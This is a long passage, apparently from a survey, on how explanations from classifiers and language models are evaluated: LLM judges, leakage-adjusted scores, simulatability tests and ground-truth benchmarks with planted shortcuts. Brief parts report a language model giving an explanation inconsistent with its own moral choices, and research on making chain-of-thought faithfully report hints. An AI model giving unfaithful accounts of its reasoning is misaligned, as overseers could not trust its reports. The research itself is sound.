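Llama agreed most with the expert, at 0.40, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. That covers almost no agreement to substantial agreement, so 30 sets are too few to show whether Llama could replace the expert.

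In the lower half of the table, rewording the comments raised the agreement between Mixtral and Gemma from 0.52 to 0.87, but each model's agreement with the expert hardly changed. A tester who had only the models might have concluded from this rise that the verdicts had become more reliable. Agreement among language models therefore can't replace a comparison with people.

Agreement on whether the highlights supported a violation was lower, at most 0.29. This may be partly because Expert B judged whether the highlights supported a violation, while the models were asked whether the highlights connected the legal article to the facts of the case. For example, a passage can show that a case concerns family life without suggesting that anyone violated the right to family life.

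Judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. For one set of 25 fragments about a Moscow flat, Expert B and all three models answered that the highlights didn't support a violation, which counts as full agreement under kappa. Expert B called the fragments random words, while Gemma, prompted without examples, described them as a coherent property dispute that had nothing to do with private life.

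### Faults and controls

Language models have three weaknesses as judges of sufficiency. First, a model's training data may have included the label. Judgments of the European Court are public, so a name and a date may be enough for the model to identify a case it was trained on. Namazov and colleagues also tried a model trained on legal texts, and its answers sometimes seemed to include memorised training data. Second, a model can often get the label right without identifying the case, by choosing the more common label. The full collection has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, so always answering "violation" would be right 91% of the time. Third, a model may use outside knowledge even when instructed to ignore it.

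The second weakness is sensitivity to wording. Llama's kappa on the question of support fell from 0.29 to 0.12 when the prompt included the expert's examples, though with 30 sets this could be chance. The third is inconsistency. The models often gave different verdicts on a set that the expert had judged easily. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word, as Namazov and colleagues did, removes random variation between runs but not the effect of changing the prompt.

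Three control inputs help to detect these faults:

| Control | What the judge receives | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | The usual question with no highlight | The judge still names the right label, or calls the evidence sufficient |
| Random | Passages from the same input, as many and as long as the real highlights | The judge accepts them nearly as often as the real ones |
| Wrong label | Highlights chosen to support a different label | The judge sticks to the original label, or accepts any label that the question suggests |

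In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 60% of a selector's highlights, 45% of random passages and 10% of blanks. The selector's choices then account for only 15 points of its 60% score. The low rate for blanks shows that the judge seldom relies on prior knowledge alone, and the rate for random passages shows that many passages from these inputs are enough to identify the label.

If a wrong-label control shows a judge only the complaints from a positive film review, the judge should answer "negative". That answer shows that the judge is reading the highlight. A judge who still answers "positive" has probably recognised the review.

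The court study used none of these controls, so it can't show which fault caused the disagreements. All ten cases also ended in a finding of violation, so a judge biased towards finding violations would never have faced a case where that answer was wrong. A tester should include cases with both outcomes, ask each question in at least two wordings, and swap the order of the possible answers.

### Stronger models and narrower questions

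The three models in the court study date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compares ten language models with two groups of Korean lawyers as judges of answers to 44 legal problems. The stronger models, from the GPT and Gemini families, agreed significantly with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed only to a limited extent. This suggests that the choice of models partly explains the poor agreement in the court study. But the judges in the Korean study also had an easier task. They used a checklist of legal issues to mark whether the answer mentioned each one and reached the right conclusion on it, whereas the models in the court study had to decide from fragments whether they had enough evidence.

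*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) uses a much newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, to check whether written reasons are properly grounded. The judge accepted 247 reasons, and a majority of human raters also accepted 238 of them. In 33 of the 42 disagreements, the judge rejected a reason that people had accepted. The judge is therefore useful as a strict first filter, though it will reject some good explanations. A verdict cost about 1.7 cents, compared with an estimated 60 cents for three people who each spend a minute on it.

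Testers can copy this arrangement for highlights. The model judges everything, and people check a random sample of both its acceptances and its rejections. If they checked only acceptances, they would never find out that the model was too strict.

### Judging regions of an image

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, checked a vision-language judge against people on a larger scale. They wanted to describe in words what a vision-language model stores about one small patch of a picture. The judge, GPT-5, received the picture with a red box around the patch and its neighbours, a close-up of the boxed area, and five candidate words. It decided whether any word fitted something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture.

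The researchers labelled 1,020 examples themselves and compared their majority votes with the judge's answers. The two agreed in 84.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.68. Both answers were common, so the agreement expected by chance works out to about 51%. In the invented example with the expert and the 40 sets, raw agreement was similar, at 80%, but kappa was only 0.33.

This is a much stronger check than 30 sets from ten cases, but the human raters had designed the method themselves, and on average fewer than two of them labelled each example. The kappa also pools three methods with very different success rates. A judge can score well on this mixture by recognising which method is generally better, even if it is less reliable on individual examples from any one method. Reporting kappa separately for each method would reveal this.

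Two details of Krojer and colleagues' design are worth copying. They found that the judge did better with single words than with whole sentences, because the extra context led it to find connections that weren't there. They also tested the judge on descriptions from a system that had barely begun training, which should have been close to random. The judge accepted about 12% of these, compared with 71% after full training. Like the random control, this test shows how often the judge finds a match where there should be hardly any.

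The judge saw the whole picture, so its answers show whether the words fitted the region, not whether the region was enough to label the picture. To test sufficiency, a tester would hide everything outside the red box and ask the judge what the picture shows.

### Similarity to a reference text

Some language-model judges compare an explanation with a reference answer. *OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts where people will look in an image and explains why in words. The judge, GPT-4.1, scores each explanation by whether it names the same regions as a reference text and gives consistent reasons. Another language model wrote the reference texts from the image and a map of where people had looked, and an expert corrected the ones that failed a check. GPT-4.1's scores correlate well with human ratings.

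A score against a reference explanation measures agreement with that one explanation. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", a highlight of "superb" is sufficient for the label, but it would score badly against a reference that names only "brilliant". A highlight can also match the reference perfectly because people and the reference model both treat it as strong evidence, even though the classifier relied on something else. A judge that sees the reference also has the answer, so it can't test whether the highlight alone is enough to infer that answer.

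### Software in place of human participants

Training a small model on exactly what people would see is a less expensive way to predict how well they will do. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, call such models agents. In one of their tasks, participants saw a data point, the explained model's prediction and an explanation, and had to say whether the prediction would rise if one feature increased. The agents learned the task from up to 1,000 examples. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions, and 20 people saw each kind of explanation.

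| Explanation shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agents' results correctly predicted that LIME would help people most. They did not predict how well people would do, and small differences in the agents' results did not hold for people. Agents did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, while people did slightly worse, though the difference for people was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues recommend using agents only to choose which explanations to include in a study with people.

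An agent trained on highlights can also learn a code, as the jointly trained predictors in earlier sections did. People who practise with feedback could do the same, so practice questions should use highlights that don't come from the selector under test.

People may also miss a signal that an agent would find immediately. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave participants with machine-learning experience artificial highlights that followed simple rules and nearly revealed the answer. Participants correctly chose which of two models would classify an image correctly 75.6% of the time with these highlights and 67.8% without any. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause, and participants interpreted the highlights in very different ways. When people fail a sufficiency test, the highlight may therefore contain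 enough evidence, but they didn't know how to use it.

Language models can play the participants without any training, but the evidence that they can replace people is poor. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) repeats 12 well-known human experiments with simulated participants and finds limited and inconsistent agreement with the original results. Neither larger models nor combinations of models reliably did better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and finds the simulated users unreliable as substitutes for people in tests of AI agents. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated participants' answers also depend on the prompt's phrasing, the order of the options and the response format, so a simulated study needs the same repeated questions and controls as a language-model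 judge.

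## When the stated reason is a sentence

Language models usually explain an answer in a written sentence instead of highlighting part of the input. Unlike a highlight, a sentence can include things that aren't in the input. It may state the label outright, add outside facts, or describe something as being in the input when it isn't. It also can't be removed from the input to test what remains, because the reason was never part of it. Most of the tests in this section therefore show the judge the whole input and measure how much better it does when it also has the reason.

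A good explanation should often bring in outside facts. One true-or-false question in the dataset StrategyQA is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written reason is that he is a person and people can ride horses. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) report that reasons like this raised a judge's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points over the whole test set. Replacing each reason with "The answer is True" or "The answer is False", which explains nothing, raised it by 40.6 points, almost three times as much. High accuracy therefore shows only that the judge could get the label from the reason, which may simply have stated it.

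### Separating the reasons that give the label away

An early correction came from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They trained a small language model as the judge, with the explained model's answers as the labels. During training they randomly left out the input or the reason, so the judge learned to work from either one alone. For each test example, the judge then predicts the answer three times: from the input, from the reason, and from both. If it is right from the reason alone, the reason counts as leaking. The score, LAS, is

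LAS = ½ (gain on leaking reasons + gain on non-leaking reasons)

where the gain is the judge's accuracy with the input and the reason, minus its accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose 90 of 100 reasons leak the answer (invented numbers). On those 90 examples, the judge is right 70 times from the input alone and 90 times with the reason, a gain of 22 points. On the other ten, it is right six times from the input alone and four times with the reason, a loss of 20 points. Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 94%, even though the reasons helped only when they gave the answer away. LAS averages the changes in the two groups, so it is only about 1 point.

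Similarly, in the main test, on SNLI's sentence pairs, the judge was 93.7% accurate with one model's reasons, but LAS was −15.8 points because the non-leaking reasons tended to mislead it. Human-written reasons scored 4.3 points on the sentence pairs and 14.7 on a set of commonsense questions, while the best model's reasons scored 6.7 and 10.3.

The equal weighting makes LAS fragile. About 97% of the human reasons for sentence pairs leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half the score. If every reason leaks, the score is undefined. The leak check also can't distinguish a reason that only states the label from one that argues for it. Hase and colleagues stress that a leaking reason isn't necessarily a bad one.

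Three of the researchers also did the judge's task themselves on 600 examples. Their results correlated with the model's at 0.53 on whether a reason leaked the answer, but only at 0.29 on whether it helped. Crowdworkers' ratings were unrelated to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the reason alone gave away the answer, which suggests that such ratings are a poor way to detect leaks.

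### Measuring what a reason adds to a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each reason with a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They train one judge on restatements alone and another on restatements together with human-written reasons. With b for the restatement, r for the reason and y for the label, the score is

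REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the judge assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.40 given only the restatement and 0.80 given the reason as well (invented numbers), REV is log(0.80/0.40), or 0.69. A reason that only repeats the restatement should score about zero, and one that supports a different answer should score below zero.

In the main test, people rated reasons from four sources for 230 commonsense questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as people did. LAS and the plain gain in accuracy reversed the bottom two, and also gave high scores to bare restatements. However, REV doesn't depend on the answer being right. GPT-3 and LaMDA had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

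Some individual REV scores are odd. When the question was where to put a car near the house, a sensible reason scored 0.48, and the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored almost as high, at 0.43. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV doesn't check facts.

Another score suggests a problem with the baseline. A reason why dogs communicate by barking scored 2.11. With natural logarithms, that is possible only if the judge gave "bark" a probability of 12% or less from a restatement that already contained the answer. The judge was evidently poor at finding the answer in the restatement, so REV may partly reward a reason that helps the judge find it. Jiang and colleagues found that repeating the question earned a high score of 0.436, which fits this interpretation.

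### Training the judge to ignore the leak

RORA, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, tries to make the judge indifferent to leaked labels:

1. Train a very simple model to guess the label from the reasons alone, and mark the words it relies on most. It is too simple to follow an argument, so these words are probably leaks.
2. Have another model rewrite the marked words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" also gets a version reading "The answer is False", but the example keeps its correct label.
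3. Train the judge on all the versions, with a penalty if the best way to predict the label differs between them.

Blanking out the marked words would be simpler, but the grammar around a gap can reveal that it hid a "not".

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x), where p₀ is the probability from a separate judge that sees only the question x. Suppose that judge gives "True" a probability of 0.55 for the horse question (the numbers are again invented). With the facts about people and horses, the trained judge gives it 0.62, so the reason scores log(0.62/0.55) = 0.12. If the reason is only "The answer is True", an ordinary judge might give 0.99, for a score of 0.59. A judge that has learned to ignore the leak might give 0.57, for a score of 0.04.

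The table shows how four measures scored different kinds of reason on StrategyQA. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

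Only RORA scores the facts well above the bare answer and gives them nearly the same score when someone adds the answer. It also ranked reasons from four language models in the same order as human raters. For individual reasons, its correlation with the human ratings was a modest 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV.

The tester has to choose how many words to mark and how heavy the penalty should be. Jiang and colleagues found that a wide range of settings worked, but with a very heavy penalty the judge stopped using the reasons and every score fell towards zero. RORA doesn't check facts either. Like EVAL-X, it trains its judge on the correct answers, so it doesn't test what the explained model relied on.

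### Checking that the reason describes the image

None of these three measures would reliably detect a reason that describes something absent from the input. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in a system that names a bird's species and explains the choice in a sentence. An earlier version justified the label "Pigeon Guillemot" by mentioning an orange beak, although the bird in the photograph had a black one. A text generator can make this mistake if it learns which features are typical of a species and mentions them whether or not they appear in the picture.

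Their remedy is a *phrase critic*. The system writes 100 candidate explanations and splits each into phrases such as "red head" and "black beak". A separate network finds the region of the image that best matches each phrase and scores the match. The critic combines these results into one score for the whole sentence, and the system picks an explanation that is fluent and matches the image well.

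To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues paired correct descriptions with copies in which they had changed a colour or size, such as "red head" to "black head". Descriptions of other birds would have made the task too easy, because a cardinal looks nothing like a crow. On 100 test images, 85% of the features mentioned in the explanations chosen with the critic fitted the image, compared with 79% when the system chose by fluency alone.

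The critic can show that the bird has a black beak, but not that the classifier used the beak. Hendricks and colleagues present their sentences as justifications of the label, not as descriptions of how the network works.

### Taking the reasons away before the test

A leaked label is useless to a judge who has to label a different input. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, build their test on this idea. The explained model is the *teacher* and the judge is a *student* that learns to imitate it. One student trains on the teacher's labels alone and another on the labels with explanations. Both then predict the teacher's labels for new inputs without any explanations:

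value of explanations = accuracy of the student trained with them − accuracy of the student trained without them

They give the example of someone studying past university applications to predict an admissions committee's decisions. The explanation "We received far too many applications" reveals that an applicant was rejected but doesn't help predict the next decision.

The experiments used highlights, although the design would also work with sentences. People labelled and highlighted 600 film reviews. When training pushed a student's attention towards the highlighted words, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5%, giving the explanations a value of 6 points. A student trained to reproduce the highlights as a second task got 75.2%, slightly worse than without them. A low value can therefore mean that the training method made poor use of a good explanation.

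Pruthi and colleagues also tried highlights that encode the label, marking the first tenth of the words for a positive review and the next tenth for a negative one. With 1,000 reviews and the attention method, these highlights lowered a student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%, while the teacher's own attention weights raised it to 93.9%. But the test doesn't fully protect against such a code. With a weaker student, 4,000 reviews and highlighting as a second task, the code raised accuracy from 71.1% to 77.4%, and highlighting random words raised it to 75.8%. The extra task apparently helped the student regardless of which words were highlighted.

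Some later researchers also give the student the explanations at test time. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) do this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, but they use only highlights because a written reason could leak the label.

### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

Researchers now often test a language model's explanation by showing the judge one answer with its explanation and asking it to predict the model's answer to a related question. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an outsider can use it to predict exactly when the model will refuse.

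The strongest result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, and on moral dilemmas. The test runs as follows:

1. The explained model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure.
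3. A judge sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The explained model answers the second case, which shows whether the judge was right.

There were 7,000 such pairs and five language models as judges. If a judge is already right most of the time without the explanation, it has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

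normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, because the error rate has fallen by a third.

Every model's explanations helped, with a normalized gain between 11.0% and 36.5% and a plain gain between 3.8 and 10.8 points. The normalized gain varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

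To test whether the models' explanations drew on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

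Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five judges. In one dilemma, driving straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average gain can't rule out such cases.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned highlights into written explanations. It found that filling a fixed template with the important sentences helped a judge substantially more than having a language model rewrite the explanation fluently, so good prose doesn't seem to be what helps the judge.

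A judge may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models explained examples and asked them to predict a classifier's labels for new texts. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A judge that always gave the true label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, judges that saw the class names but no examples or explanations scored over 70%, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference.

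Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" created a new leak. An "explanation" that only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" then beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of empty explanation as a control, testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several judges.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) guard against the same shortcut by keeping only follow-up questions on which the judge's own answer differs from the explained model's. They then reward the model when the judge predicts its answers correctly, to train it to write reasoning that makes its behaviour predictable. Training improved the judge's accuracy on these general follow-up questions by only about 2 points.

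The effect was much larger when the question contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the judge had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. A score that balances missed cases against false alarms rose by 35 points. The improvement didn't carry over to hints against an answer, so the model had learned to report hints in favor of an answer more reliably, but not influences in general.

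## Comparing models on data where the right highlight is known

A tester who plants a hint in a question knows what a good explanation ought to mention, which is an advantage over using an ordinary question. A *ground-truth set* extends this advantage to a whole dataset. For every input, the tester knows which features an explanation should highlight and can compare them with the features a selector highlights.

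Testers commonly make data with known right highlights in four ways. The simplest is to invent a rule and generate labels from it, so the relevant features are the ones in the rule. For images, a tester can paste an object into a scene and treat its outline as the right highlight. A graphics program can also build each object from separate parts, which the tester can remove one at a time. Finally, people can mark the evidence in real photographs or texts, as they did for ERASER.

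Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that "ground truth" can mean the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence a particular model. These can differ whenever a model has learned something other than the intended rule. Invented rules and human annotations provide the first kind of ground truth, while removing part of the input and measuring the change in the output provides the second.

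### When one feature decides which rule applies

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X on three artificial datasets called S1, S2 and S3. Each example consists of eleven random numbers. In S1, the sign of the eleventh determines which of two rules sets the probability p of a positive label:

if x₁₁ < 0: p = 1 / (1 + exp(x₁x₂))

otherwise: p = 1 / (1 + exp(x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4))

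Three features therefore matter in about half of the examples and five in the rest. The feature x₁₁ matters in all of them and has the same role as troponin in the chest-pain example. S2 replaces the second rule with one that uses features 7 to 10, and S3 combines the two four-feature rules. The table gives the results for S1, S2 and S3 in that order.

| Method | Deciding feature selected | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant |
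|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 98.4%, 96.7%, 93.5% | 10.7%, 6.3%, 2.6% |
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 78.5%, 81.1%, 81.0% | 22.0%, 20.2%, 19.0% |
| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 80.6%, 80.4%, 86.3% | 1.3%, 3.1%, 1.1% |
| BASE-X | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 84.7%, 75.6%, 83.5% | 1.3%, 1.6%, 1.1% |

Only REAL-X always selected the deciding feature. In theory, joint training should make the other three methods leave it out every time. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where it was selected to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed number of selections, which left room for extra features.

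REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X, which the paper attributes to its predictor having to work with random selections. L2X selected the most, partly because it has to select a fixed number of features per example. In S1 that number was four, so it had to include an irrelevant feature whenever only three mattered. But 19.0% of its selections were also irrelevant in S3, where it selected five features and five always mattered.

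The judge's accuracy barely reflected this. On S1 it was 68.6% for REAL-X, 68.5% for BASE-X, 68.4% for L2X and 66.8% for INVASE. Across all three datasets, the largest drop in accuracy from a method's own predictor to the judge was 4.5 points, well below the 10% threshold that Hsia and colleagues use. Yet BASE-X left out the deciding feature in at least 65% of examples, so a ground-truth set can expose omissions that a sufficiency test would miss.

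### Scoring the match

Suppose a person marks the ten bold words in the film review from the first section, "the two leads are superb" and "I left the cinema smiling". A selector highlights six words: "plot drags", "leads are superb" and "smiling". Four of the six are among the person's ten.

- *Token F1* balances precision, the share of the selector's words that the person also marked (4/6), against recall, the share of the person's words that the selector found (4/10). It equals 2 × 4 / (6 + 10) = 0.50.
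- *Overlap*, or intersection over union, divides the shared words by all the words that either of them marked. It equals 4/12 = 0.33.
- *Pointing accuracy* considers only the selector's top-ranked word. If that word is "superb", the score is 1, because the person marked it too. The tester then averages over many inputs.

For images, pixels take the place of words. Token F1 and overlap always rank two highlights of the same input in the same order, because F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

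High pointing accuracy is easy to achieve when the marked region is large. The person marked 10 of the review's 18 words, so a randomly chosen word would score 1 in 56% of cases. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) compared three smile-detecting networks with regions of the face. For all three, the strongest pixel was on the skin more than 99% of the time, probably because the skin region is large.

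Overlap and F1 also depend on a cutoff if the selector gives every pixel a weight. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, show this with a heat map of some trees. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 increased precision from 0.29 to 0.66 and reduced recall from 0.48 to 0.11. They prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which needs no cutoff. The AUC is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region has a higher weight than a random pixel outside it, so random weights would score about 0.5.

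These measures treat every marked feature as equally important. Calculated from the average rates on S1, F1 would be about 0.94 for REAL-X and about 0.91 for BASE-X, but these scores do not show how often BASE-X omitted the deciding feature. If a dataset has such a feature, testers should report separately how often each method selects it.

### Birds with removable parts

Early image sets mostly tested whether the highlight was in the right place. CLEVR-XAI consists of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, so the right highlight covers the objects that determine the answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe two other designs. One pastes objects from one photo collection into scenes from another and gives each picture an object label and a scene label, so the right highlight depends on which label the model predicts. The other builds mosaics from images of several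 classes and checks whether the highlight for a class falls on the matching tiles.

*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) assigns an exact importance to every pixel. But it checks these values against LIME, one of the methods such a dataset is supposed to test.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured the importance of a bird's part from the model's own behaviour, as the fall in its raw score for the species when that part is missing. They generated 50,500 pictures of 50 imaginary bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Their program can redraw a bird without its beak, so no blank patch remains. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data and labelled each one with every species it could still be, so an incomplete bird is not an out-of-distribution input.

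This design also allows a sufficiency test without artificial fills. The tester keeps only the parts the explanation marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. However, the importance scores come from removing one part at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify the bird, both can appear unimportant, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the earlier review. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that treating parts separately is a simplification.

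In tests of 24 combinations of network and explanation method, many methods found the important areas, but all were weak at ranking the parts by importance. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted FunnyBirds to other kinds of data in September 2026. They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each outline into a time series by recording its distance from the bird's centre. They also generated tables with three features. To calculate their similarity score, they take the smaller of the true and estimated importance for each feature and add up the results. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

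| Data | Best method | Similarity | Worst method | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.38 | LIME | 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE | 0.52 | KernelSHAP | 0.01 |
| Tables | Gradients | 0.98 | LIME | 0.56 |

The results for images and time series were poor and varied widely between inputs. LIME came last on silhouettes by this score but first on a version of AUC, with 0.93. It could separate the bird from the background but could not identify which parts of the bird mattered.

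A selector can score well on a ground-truth set because it measures importance in nearly the same way as the benchmark, which makes the near-perfect result for tables less impressive. For tables, the true importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when that feature falls by one step of 0.01. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, which is almost the same quantity. Integrated gradients measure something different, because they compare the input with a row of zeros, and they scored only 0.64.

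Other recent benchmarks also use artificial data. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models whose formulas are known, so the tester can calculate the correct importance of each feature relative to a chosen baseline input. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares selectors on artificial tables and finds that none is best in every setting.

Matching human annotations is also difficult. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* compares seven selectors on two collections of artworks in which people had drawn boxes around figures and symbols. The best selector's box had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the human box in 30% of cases in one collection and 15% in the other. In the first collection, it reached that overlap for 53% of large objects but only 7% of small ones. The selectors were explaining CLIP, which had no special training on these artworks, so some of the failures may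 come from CLIP rather than the selectors.

### A bad explanation or a shortcut?

In the husky photographs, a highlight of the snow scores zero against a human outline of the dog. If the classifier relied on the dog, the selector highlighted the wrong region. But if the classifier relied on the snow, the highlight is right and reveals a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task.

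A model can also rely on different evidence than the annotator did without using a shortcut. Bang and colleagues trained the same network three times to recognise smiles, and all three versions were 92% or 93% accurate. In the first, the strongest pixel was on the mouth in 84% of photographs. In the second, it was on the mouth in 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. The third used both the mouth and the nose. If a benchmark counted only the mouth as correct, the second version's highlights would score close to zero, even if they correctly showed what that version used.

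Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make this a general objection in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. Using a fixed answer for each input rewards the same highlight for every model, which hides the differences between models that explanations should reveal. Their test, AXE, has no fixed answer. It finds the inputs most similar to the original on the highlighted features and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original. AXE has the same problem as judges that copy the explained model, because a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it.

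*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* and uses the same backgrounds for every class. Because the background doesn't predict the label, an accurate model has to use the shape.

Another approach is to plant a shortcut and confirm that the model uses it. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of each MNIST digit. They trained one network with colours that matched the digits and another with random colours, then tested both networks under each condition.

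| Colours in training | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Strongest pixel on digit | Strongest pixel on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Matching | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The second network's accuracy fell by more than half when the colours became random, so it relied on the square. A failure to highlight the square would therefore have been an error in the selector, but plain gradients did highlight it.

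The network also used evidence other than the square. With random colours, it still identified 46.1% of the digits, compared with the 10% expected by chance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes the same effect with watermarks on pictures of zebras. The network kept learning to recognise the animals, but relied more on the watermark as the watermark became more predictive. A highlight should therefore include the planted cue, but other parts of the highlight may also be right.

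*Hide and Seek* (2026), unrelated to the similarly named selector by Ellinson and colleagues, varies the strength of the cue by training separate classifiers with a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. The difference in accuracy with and without the block measures how much each classifier relies on it. The output of the explanation method being tested tracked this reliance closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. This test is more informative than a single planted cue because the method must also distinguish weak reliance from strong.

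The same approach works for text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how Bastings and colleagues planted words as shortcuts, confirmed that the classifier used them, and checked whether selectors ranked them near the top. Some datasets already contain shortcuts. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the example of "spielberg", which predicts a positive film review because audiences tend to like his films.

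A good match with human annotations can also mislead, especially if a developer trains the model to produce it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a type of background, and a tint over the whole image. They confirmed that the networks used the shortcuts, then tried to correct this with different kinds of extra training.

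Penalising highlights outside the clothes raised the share of importance on the clothes by up to 14 points on average. But accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothes raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the highlights less. The penalty mostly changed the explanations, not the networks' behaviour. The tint was harder to correct because it also covered the clothes, and no outline can separate such a shortcut from the real evidence.

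### What a fair comparison between models needs

Comparing several selectors on one model is fairly simple, but comparing the explanations of several models is harder because the test itself may affect each model differently.

Models differ in how well they handle fragments, so a tester needs to score all the highlights with the same judge, trained on the true labels, to make the scores comparable. To compare faithfulness instead, the tester can train a separate judge to copy each model, using the same network design, masks and amount of training for every judge.

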